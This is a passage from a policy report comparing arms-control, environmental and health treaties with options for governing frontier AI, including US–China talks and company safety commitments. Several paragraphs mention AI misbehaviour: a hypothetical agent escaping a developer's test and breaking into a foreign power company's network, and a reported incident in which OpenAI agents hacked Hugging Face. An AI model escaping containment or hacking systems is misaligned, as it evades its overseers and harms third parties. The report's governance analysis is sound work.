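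The two cases may not show that a convener can win over industry by letting it help design the inspections early, because chemical companies had much less to lose. Hardly any of them sold weapons, their reputation had suffered when Iraq used foreign supplies to make poison gas, and the treaty's trade restrictions would have hurt exporters in countries that stayed out. The inspectors' task was also easier, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of known compounds, while a biological one can start from a small sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and its owner can clean up quickly.

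The Bush administration also had its own reasons for rejecting the biological protocol. It argued that the visits would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work. Other governments still disagreed about export controls. The drug industry's opposition made it easier for the administration to refuse, but it might well have refused anyway.

### Landmines: a ban without the major military powers

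In 1996 Canada invited governments to write a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, after talks that required consensus had produced only partial limits. Russia and China did not take part. The United States came to the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997 and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. It could not block the treaty on its own because a two-thirds majority could adopt the text.

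The Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 parties, of which 157 report holding no mine stocks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists China, Russia, India and the United States among the 35 states outside the treaty.

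The effect on holdouts is harder to measure. The first survey put world stocks at more than 250 million mines in 108 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019). The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) gives a fall from 160 million to about 50 million in 2019. Even with the lower starting figure, destruction by the treaty's members explains only about half of the fall. The rest must come from destruction elsewhere and from lower estimates of what other states hold.

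Production and trade changed more clearly. By 2009 at least 38 producers had stopped, leaving 13 actual or potential ones, and the open trade in mines had ended, according to Global Issues. In 2018 Myanmar's was the only government outside the treaty to use mines. According to campaigners' findings in Counter-IED Report's *Strong global mine ban norm marred by improvised mines trend*, the stigma against mines "affects even those who have not joined".

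That restraint has weakened. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as countries outside the treaty that have recently used mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes evidence that the United States, also outside the treaty, may have dropped mines in Iran in March 2026, although these were antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

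The treaty also lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five border Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine, which is still a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines.

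The former members plan to rearm on a large scale. *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines. That is more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to begin producing a million mines in 2028.

Supporters cite the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that willing states can create a norm without the great powers. Sceptics say most members gave up a weapon they did not expect to need. The five withdrawals fit that explanation, because these countries left once a neighbour outside the treaty became a greater threat. Lebanon fits it less well because it joined during a conflict. The ban has probably influenced states outside it as long as using mines would do them more political harm than military good, but it has given members little protection against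 a holdout once that changed.

### Nuclear weapons: a ban without any of their owners

Campaigners used a similar approach for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

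The nine nuclear-armed states still have about 12,000 warheads. The total has fallen since the nuclear ban treaty was adopted in 2017, but mainly because the United States and Russia have kept dismantling weapons they had already retired. The Mine Ban Treaty achieved more, since its members had stocks to destroy. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty reply that it aims to stigmatize the weapons over decades, and that some investors now avoid companies that make them. Germany and Norway attended the first meeting of the treaty's parties in 2022 as observers, which suggests that a state can engage with a ban it is not ready to join.

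The exclusive format of the 2017 talks is not to blame for the lack of disarmament. The nuclear-armed states chose to boycott the talks, and if their consent had been required, they could have blocked the text and there would probably have been no ban. They have that power in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has not agreed on a new treaty since the 1990s.

### Plastics: producers inside and no agreement

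In the plastics talks, the states and companies with most to lose have taken part from the start. In March 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly asked for a binding treaty covering the full life cycle of plastic, from production to disposal. Work began that year on a two-year timeline (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The negotiators never settled whether they could vote if consensus failed. They put that rule in brackets, which usually mark text that has not been agreed, so in practice a few states can hold up everyone else.

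The plastics treaty session in Geneva in August 2025 drew 183 states and 400 observer organizations (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *2nd Part of the 5th Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, 2025). The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted 234 lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries, up from 221 at the previous session (Break Free From Plastic, *Fossil Fuel and Petrochemical Lobbyists Overrun Plastics Treaty Negotiations INC-5.2*, 2025). At least 19 had places in national delegations (The Indian Panorama, *Plastics Treaty*), including six in Egypt's and four in Kazakhstan's (IPEN, *Plastic treaty talks overrun by fossil fuel lobbyists, campaigners say*). Lobbyists in delegations had an advantage over observers because a delegation's members can help write their government's position.

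The session failed. States that wanted a strong treaty objected that the chair's draft had no real legal obligations, while oil producers said it crossed their "red lines", according to TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil as nations reject draft*. The chair later resigned, and a one-day session in February 2026 dealt only with electing officers. His successor, Julio Cordano, has relied on informal meetings. The September meeting in Bangkok excluded civil society observers and the media, according to News' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

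Cordano then released a revised text that would put the production of raw plastic outside the treaty's scope. Ocean Conservancy called it a disgrace in *A Gut Punch*, and another critic, in SEJ's *New Plastics Treaty Doc 'Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis'* (2026), compared it to an American and Saudi wish list. Heads of delegation are to meet in January 2027, before formal talks in Nairobi in March. The text is informal and many parts are still in brackets, so governments could still restore limits on production.

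Negotiations can succeed under consensus and stall under majority voting. The Chemical Weapons Convention came out of a forum that worked by consensus. Members of the International Maritime Organization can adopt emissions rules for ships by a two-thirds majority, yet in October 2025 they postponed a package they had approved in principle six months earlier, as PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* explains. Many people blame consensus for the failure to agree a plastics treaty. Down To Earth's *Consensus fails to unlock global plastic treaty negotiations in Geneva* argues that a small group of oil states and plastic producers in effect paralysed the process, and The Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* (2025) reports that some governments have proposed majority voting. A vote could produce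 a text, but the outvoted producers could refuse to join.

Poor management of the talks did some of the damage. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the chair closed the working groups with two days left and issued a text that many delegates thought ignored their work. One delegate said that constructive conversations came only on the last day, among about 15 countries. According to the same report, better management would not have removed the main dispute, which is over whether the treaty should cover production. Some governments want production left out and claim a sovereign right to exploit their natural resources.

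The lobbyists' influence is harder to isolate. After the talks turned to closed meetings, the next text moved towards the producers' position. If the lobbyists' presence as observers had been the main obstacle, closing the meetings should have helped the states that wanted limits on production. This is only one observation, and lobbyists can also influence governments at home. Still, it suggests that excluding companies achieves little when governments share their interests.

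### What the seven cases have in common

| Case | Role of those who stood to lose | Result | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Companies outside the talks; Article 5.3 limits their influence on policy | Over 180 parties; interference scores worse in 46 countries, better in 34 | Smoking was already falling in many rich countries |
| Montreal Protocol | Companies advise on technical panels; states decide | About 99% of controlled substances gone | Profitable substitutes, few producers, aid and trade limits |
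| Chemical Weapons Convention | Companies help to design and test inspections; major powers are parties | All declared stockpiles destroyed | Companies lost little; large arsenals are hard to hide |
| Biological weapons protocol | The drug industry lobbies against visits; each state has a veto | No protocol | Difficult inspections; Washington's own objections |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Major powers stay out or leave | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five withdrawals | Most members had little need for mines |
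| Nuclear ban treaty | Nuclear-armed states boycott the talks | No nuclear-armed party | They would have refused in any forum |
| Plastics talks | Oil producers can block; companies attend as observers and in delegations | No treaty by December 2026 | Oil interests, disputes over money, poor management |

Consultation preceded two successes, but each industry involved could live with the result. Exclusion gave tobacco regulators some protection and let willing states ban mines, while leaving the most important nuclear arsenals untouched. Seven cases cannot separate causes that tend to occur together. They do suggest four conditions that matter more than the formal role of the opponents:

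- Those who give something up can replace it or do without it. DuPont had other products to sell and most chemical companies had no weapons business, whereas oil producers have no equally profitable use for oil that customers stop buying.
- A small number of actors control the restricted activity. This made CFCs easier to phase out than tobacco, which farmers grow in many countries.
- Inspectors can detect a serious breach without learning secrets that a company or an army needs to protect.
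- The agreement either includes the actors that could undo it or is worth having without them. A country that clears its own minefields saves lives even if Russia keeps its mines. A country without nuclear weapons gains no such protection by banning them.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI comes closest to meeting the condition about the number of actors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it with nuclear technology. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He concludes that international rules could focus on five to ten of the largest companies. He also says the comparison would weaken if algorithms became more efficient, training were spread over many sites, or adding computing power stopped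 improving models. Any of these could let more developers reach the frontier, or let them reach it with less visible equipment.

Some rules are easier to inspect for than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and notes that researchers call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A limit on the size of training runs could therefore work somewhat like the limits on chemical weapons, with inspectors who count chips and check how companies use them. Belfield also mentions chemical weapons inspections as a precedent. But the limit would need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computation. The proposals in the review already differ by a factor of 10,000 on where the lowest threshold should be.

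A rule about what a model can do, or whether it is safe, is closer to the biological case. The same review reports that small changes to a test's wording can change the results significantly and that no set of tests can anticipate every danger. The British government's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Passing a test would not prove that a developer had kept its promise, and a thorough inspection might expose the methods the developer most wants to protect. Negotiators could start with limits on computing power, which are easier to check, and invite developers to help design and try out the tests, as chemical companies did with plant inspections.

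AI only partly meets the condition about substitutes. A developer can keep selling its existing models during a slowdown, and one with a large safety budget might welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals could not afford. DuPont's support for CFC limits is a precedent, and also a warning about capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. But a government that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces has no obvious substitute. Consulting companies won't remove its reason to object, so the government itself has to be part of the bargain.

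Finally, an agreement on frontier AI would achieve much less without the United States and China. Countries with no frontier developer could ban dangerous training runs, but like most parties to the nuclear ban, they would have little to give up. They could still gain from rules on how companies use AI within their borders, just as tobacco controls help a country whatever its neighbours do. However, no national rule can protect them from a risk that one developer could impose on the whole world.

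## Deciding whether a rival state belongs at the table

A convener may accept that an agreement on frontier AI needs both the United States and China but still not know when to invite the more reluctant of the two, or what powers to give it. Most writing on the subject is about how the United States should deal with China. But the reluctant state can also be the United States, which has rejected international steps on AI that China accepted.

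### What each power has signed since 2023

Britain invited China to part of its November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, despite objections from within the governing party. A Chinese vice-minister came, and China signed the summit's declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, Britain met a smaller group of friendly governments and leading developers, who agreed to cooperate on testing new models before release. China was not part of that agreement or the practical work that followed.

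In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions at the United Nations. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries build skills and infrastructure. Their positions diverged after that.

| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
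| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN vote to appoint the scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts is binding, so a convener can learn more from who refused to sign than from who signed. In Paris the United States and Britain both declined, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A year later in New Delhi the United States accepted a declaration built on voluntary cooperation, while the head of its delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. The United States seems to object less to joint statements than to any hint that an international body might supervise its companies. On military AI, where China and the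 United States each have the most to give up, China joined neither text and the United States endorsed only the first.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to describe the gravest shared risks and that China sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on chip exports. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives much the same account and concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. Both authors are American, and a Chinese participant might say that export controls were the real subject and that the Americans avoided it.

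Biden and Xi Jinping did agree later that year that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks this was sensible but doubts it can serve as a model, because he sees no other military field in which either government would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

Talks resumed under Donald Trump, who discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In September the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism they use for trade, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it. During Xi's state visit that week, the leaders agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was planned for November, according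 to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

By November Trump had apparently changed his mind. He met Xi for an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day he told reporters that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control, but mentions no guardrails.

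The understanding on military AI is just as loose. Bessent is the source for it, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow a drone to choose its own target in a minor operation. Without a written text, each government can apply whichever version suits it.

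During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. This can be consistent with his promise to Xi, because an administration that rejects a global regulator may still accept a deal between two governments in which it has a veto.

Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News wrote that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the session took place. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report of 1 December on US-China relations, covers the leaders' meetings and a new chip dispute but does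 not mention the November session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### Diplomats, finance officials or engineers

A delegation can only negotiate what its members understand and have authority to promise. If the American accounts are right, the Chinese diplomats at the Geneva talks lacked the technical understanding. They could state their government's objection to export controls, but they were poorly equipped to discuss how a developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

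The 2026 talks have a different weakness. In *AI Dialogue with China*, R Street, an American free-market think tank, argues that the Treasury is the right department for tariffs and currencies but should not set technical norms for AI. R Street fears that finance officials will want a result to show at the next summit and will produce a commitment or a metric that looks precise but measures nothing useful.

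Bessent and He are finance officials who also run the trade relationship, so they can make promises on their leaders' behalf that engineers cannot. Two laboratory scientists might agree within a day on how to test a model and still be unable to promise that either government would act on a bad result. Bessent also has reason to care about AI, since he has warned that attackers could use it against American banks.

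Discussing AI safety within trade talks may do more harm than the officials' job titles. When the same two officials discuss tariffs, farm purchases, chips and AI safety in one set of meetings, either can trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Singer and McGuire both reject the most obvious trade, in which Washington would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, attended the leaders' summits in May and September. His company had a direct interest in selling more chips to China, while the heads of safety testing at the frontier developers had no comparable place.

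The incident channel shows why a delegation needs several kinds of people. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from an American developer's test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether this was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A diplomat could pass on a denial, but only the developer's engineers could find the records to support it, and only a senior official could decide to share them with a rival. The same article quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

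The Center for American Progress proposes a standing working group of officials, scientists, companies and independent safety organizations from both countries. Singer recommends that the American government consult frontier developers closely so that its negotiators don't accidentally reveal trade secrets or dangerous knowledge, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. A workable arrangement might keep senior officials in charge of decisions and let the specialists meet separately and more often, with an agenda that excludes chips.

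### The case for widening the lead first

McGuire argues that China will not yet negotiate in good faith. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model, and that it treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. They would see any limit on Chinese models the same way. He also says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he does not detail the cases.

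He thinks this is partly because China's leaders have been through nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet leaders made no progress in nuclear talks until that crisis frightened them in 1962. Nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

That leaves Washington with three options, according to McGuire. It could loosen chip controls and hope China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to change minds, or tighten controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing wants limits on American models. He prefers the last. He puts China eight months behind and thinks strict controls could stretch the lag to 18 or 24 months, since Chinese firms will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms have. China would then have little leverage, and fear of being caught would make it comply.

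McGuire also says that the hacking abilities of leading models double every four months. If so, an eight-month lead amounts to two doublings, or a fourfold advantage, and a 24-month lead amounts to six, or a 64-fold advantage. The calculation is crude, because a doubling on a test need not mean a doubling of military power, but it explains why he regards a longer lead as such a large gain. An eight-month American pause would use up an eight-month lead if Chinese developers continued at their present speed.

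He accepts a dialogue with China that is limited to safety, in which China would not yet be a party to any agreement. Others would start with friendly states. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had called for a coalition led by the United States. Such a coalition could write rules without a Chinese veto and test its inspections on members that trust each other before applying them to one they don't trust.

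But a wider American lead could reduce the chance of a deal. McGuire explains why a weaker China would accept limits but not why a far stronger United States would still offer to limit itself. His own analogy gives his case only mixed support. The test ban of 1963 came while the United States had a large nuclear advantage, but the first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. He also calls any agreement with China today impossible to verify, but he relies on better American models to detect cheating later. They might, but nobody has shown that an AI system can find a secret training run in another country.

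### The case for talking without signing

R Street welcomes dialogue but opposes any binding limit. It bases this on two treaties that failed in different ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and built freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union remained in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the countries that complied did not expect.

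According to the same argument, AI has no measurable equivalent of naval tonnage. Inspectors cannot judge a model's abilities by counting its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. States that comply would therefore fall behind those that cheat.

The examples are weaker than they look. Japan left the naval treaty openly, with two years' notice, and the United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, so Congress shares the blame for the state of the fleet. The biological convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a good argument against promises that nobody checks, but it doesn't show what inspection could achieve. R Street is right that counting parameters would not work. A limit on computing power, which inspectors could check by counting chips, would be closer to measuring tonnage.

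Singer also wants narrow talks instead of a grand bargain. He thinks a useful conversation is possible because China has begun to take extreme risks seriously, and he doesn't base his case on verification. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Singer would therefore begin with how each country tests its models, for example how to organize "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would forbid sharing how testers try to extract sensitive data from models, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself raise the risk.

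Talks of this kind need no inspectors because neither side has promised to hold back any model, but for the same reason they cannot slow a race. Even if both governments learn to recognize a dangerous model, each may still release one for fear that the other will.

### The case for bringing China into the substance

The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss the pace of AI development itself. It argues that they need only a shared understanding of how bad a loss of control would be, not mutual trust. Safety research needs time to catch up, and competition between the two countries is one of the main reasons it has so little. If Bessent meant his remark that America cannot pause because China won't, a slowdown can happen only if it includes China.

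The centre's proposal has five parts:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", narrow at first, that would call for pacing;
- the working group, with a fixed date for its next meeting;
- a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, the methods for making AI systems do what people intend and for containing them if they don't;
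- a joint statement by the two presidents.

According to the centre, sharing American safety research would be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate. Chinese developers release many models openly, so any American safety methods they adopted would protect users everywhere. The same reasoning does not apply to a pause, because a country that paused alone would fall behind.

The centre proposes that American officials start by briefing their counterparts on the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and taking questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China". McGuire thinks waiting for a shock comparable to the missile crisis is irresponsible and relies on pressure instead. Toner suggests making fuller use of a smaller shock that has already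 happened.

The proposal is least specific on the points where the two sides disagree most. It does not say how either side would check that the other had slowed down, and regular working group meetings can become a substitute for decisions. The centre admits that the two governments might not agree on a definition of "loss of control", since Chinese experts alone use the term in many senses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

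### What Beijing asks for

China set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and supported discussion of an international institution within the United Nations. China can expect support from many developing countries at the UN, and no group of American allies can settle the rules there before China joins the negotiations. China's new organization in Shanghai is based on similar reasoning.

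In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster added two principles for dealing with Washington. One was to distinguish security threats from technological competition, and the other was that the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and asked for public rules and third-party audits.

The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has mostly met the second demand. American frontier models go through the administration's unofficial licensing scheme, which exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American companies face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese companies do. State officials are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. This reply is too generous, because the post asked for public rules and the administration has kept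 its scheme secret. It could lift the scheme tomorrow, and no foreign government would be able to tell. Beijing may have chosen the demand because it was hard to meet, but an American negotiator would surely ask China for the same thing.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue should discuss"), a commentary from Chinese state media, is more practical. It proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and a severe loss of control. It also proposes rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon and with what information, and some consequence for a government that fails to report. It calls for China to take a full part in AI discussions and for more countries to be heard. Reuters reported before the September talks that Washington had floated a milder idea, that American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and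 share information about cyberattacks.

On paper, then, China has asked for a stricter reporting system than the United States has. This is weak evidence of good faith, because the recent public incidents involved American developers, so a strict duty to report would so far have applied mainly to them. China's response if a Chinese model escaped its developer's control would be a better test.

The demand to be present from the start creates a timing problem. The Center for American Progress says that Washington would want to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint testing with Beijing. If the allies settled a full text first, China could object that they had formed the kind of club it had opposed. The allies could partly avoid this objection by first agreeing only on their aims and limits and leaving the wording open.

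### Where the three cases divide

Whether to include China depends largely on how long the American lead will last. If the lead grows to two years, Washington can write rules with its friends and wait, but if it shrinks, every month of waiting weakens the American position. McGuire's own figures could support either forecast, because Chinese firms make few chips but are only eight months behind. They have kept up partly by smuggling American chips and renting them abroad, and in November the United States moved to stop the renting. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. It will take a year or more to see whether the controls widen the gap, and a convener who has to decide before then should not assume that they will.

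The three camps also disagree about whether talks are dangerous in themselves. McGuire fears that China will use them to extract technology, and R Street fears that they will drift into binding limits. Events so far give little support to either fear. The Geneva talks brought no relief from chip controls, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The United States has licensed some sales of older Nvidia chips during this period, but Trump defended those sales on commercial grounds, saying China would otherwise make its own chips. The evidence better supports the complaint that the talks have produced very little. Two and a half years after Geneva, the governments have an incident channel but have not published a definition of an incident.

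There is almost no direct evidence on whether China would keep its word about AI. Outsiders can't check the 2024 nuclear pledge, and the Bletchley Declaration contains no commitment that a government could break. Incident reporting would be a low-stakes way for each side to test the other. If a Chinese system attacked foreign computers, a prompt report from Beijing would be better evidence of good faith than speeches, and a cover-up would be a strong reason against a larger deal. The test works only for incidents that outsiders can also detect, since a government could hide the rest.

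The value of a country's signature depends on what the country is agreeing to do. R Street's objection is strong against a rule on what models may be able to do, weaker against a rule on chips that inspectors can count, and hardly applies to a duty to warn. China therefore doesn't need the same role in every agreement. An incident channel between the two countries requires both to be full parties. Scientists from both countries could compare tests without giving either government a say in the other's rules. A binding limit on training would eventually need China as a party, but it would also need inspections that do not yet exist, and a group of allies could begin developing those without China.

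The same questions apply to the United States. Washington refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the UN's scientific panel and keeps its main scheme for frontier models secret. Its president promised joint guardrails in the same week that he denounced global regulation. McGuire asks how anyone could verify Chinese compliance. Beijing can fairly ask the same about American compliance, since the US government has not said what it would let foreign inspectors see at OpenAI or Anthropic.

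## Deciding what part AI companies should have

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, a handful of companies would have to carry out the limits. The convener of the negotiations needs their help, because they know more about their models than any government does. But they would lose sales under strict limits, which is a reason to keep them out of the decision. Governments have tried several arrangements between giving companies a full say and giving them none.

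### Signing a voluntary commitment

Asking companies to sign a pledge is the fastest way to involve them. A pledge needs no parliamentary vote, and companies from rival countries can sign the same text while their governments are still arguing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025.

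Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring and managing severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to include thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before the Paris summit of February 2025.

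METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks which signatories have published a framework. In December 2025 its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered 20 signatories, 12 of which had published one. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published none. Nvidia, one of the 12, had no framework in an earlier version of the list, so some companies may have needed more time or public pressure.

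Publication was the easiest promise to check, so counting the 12 out of 20 companies that published frameworks is a lenient way to measure compliance. METR does not endorse the frameworks' contents, and each company wrote its own thresholds. An outsider would need access to unreleased models and internal test results to know whether a developer had stayed below its thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly that governments would have to back them up with formal regulation.

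The White House accord of September 2026 relies more on outside checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each must also use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

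An outside auditor would improve on Seoul, where companies mostly judged themselves. But the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can look for a lenient auditor or an easy test. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories accept that the measures may one day become law. For now, the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

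The main objection to voluntary commitments is that they can delay legislation without changing what companies do. The accord is too recent to test this. The Seoul record partly supports the objection, because eight signatories failed to keep or only partly kept an easy promise and faced no penalty.

### Writing the rules with governments

At Évian the leading developers asked for a larger role. Demis Hassabis proposed a U.S.-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Most reports of the lunch rely on an OpenAI press briefing and unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. One source said Dario Amodei wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and on the chip trade that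 excluded China.

Developers already write technical standards together, such as those for connecting models to outside tools, and they know which requirements their engineers could meet. A common standard would spare them from adapting to different rules in each country, so they have reason to support one, though they also have reason to want it to be weak.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the AI standards offer, but include governments and civil society as well as companies and make the result enforceable. Brookings also wants the standards to cover how companies behave, including whether those that control computing power give other developers access to it. Purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting rules, but governments would only appear to be acting.

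Brookings cites two precedents from finance. The first is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore the standards risk being blacklisted. The second is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose capital rules are enforced by national regulators. (Brookings says the committee was founded after the 2008 financial crisis, but central banks founded it in 1974. Its Basel III rules followed the crisis.) In both bodies, public officials write the standards and banks comment on drafts. The precedents therefore support consulting AI companies on standards more than making them co-authors.

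A company can also write the first draft of a law by itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents a legislative proposal from Anthropic that would require qualified third parties to test models above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. The draft would restrain Anthropic, but also its competitors. Legislators can use it as evidence of what one leading developer could accept. They would still need to ask smaller developers what the tests would cost them.

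### Commenting on a text that others write

The European Union gave companies a smaller role in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act had already set the legal duties, so the drafters only had to decide how developers could meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined the process in September 2024.

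Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. This made practical sense, since a company is unlikely to describe its security weaknesses in front of competitors. But in April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave developers better access to the chairs than other participants had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) says that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional.

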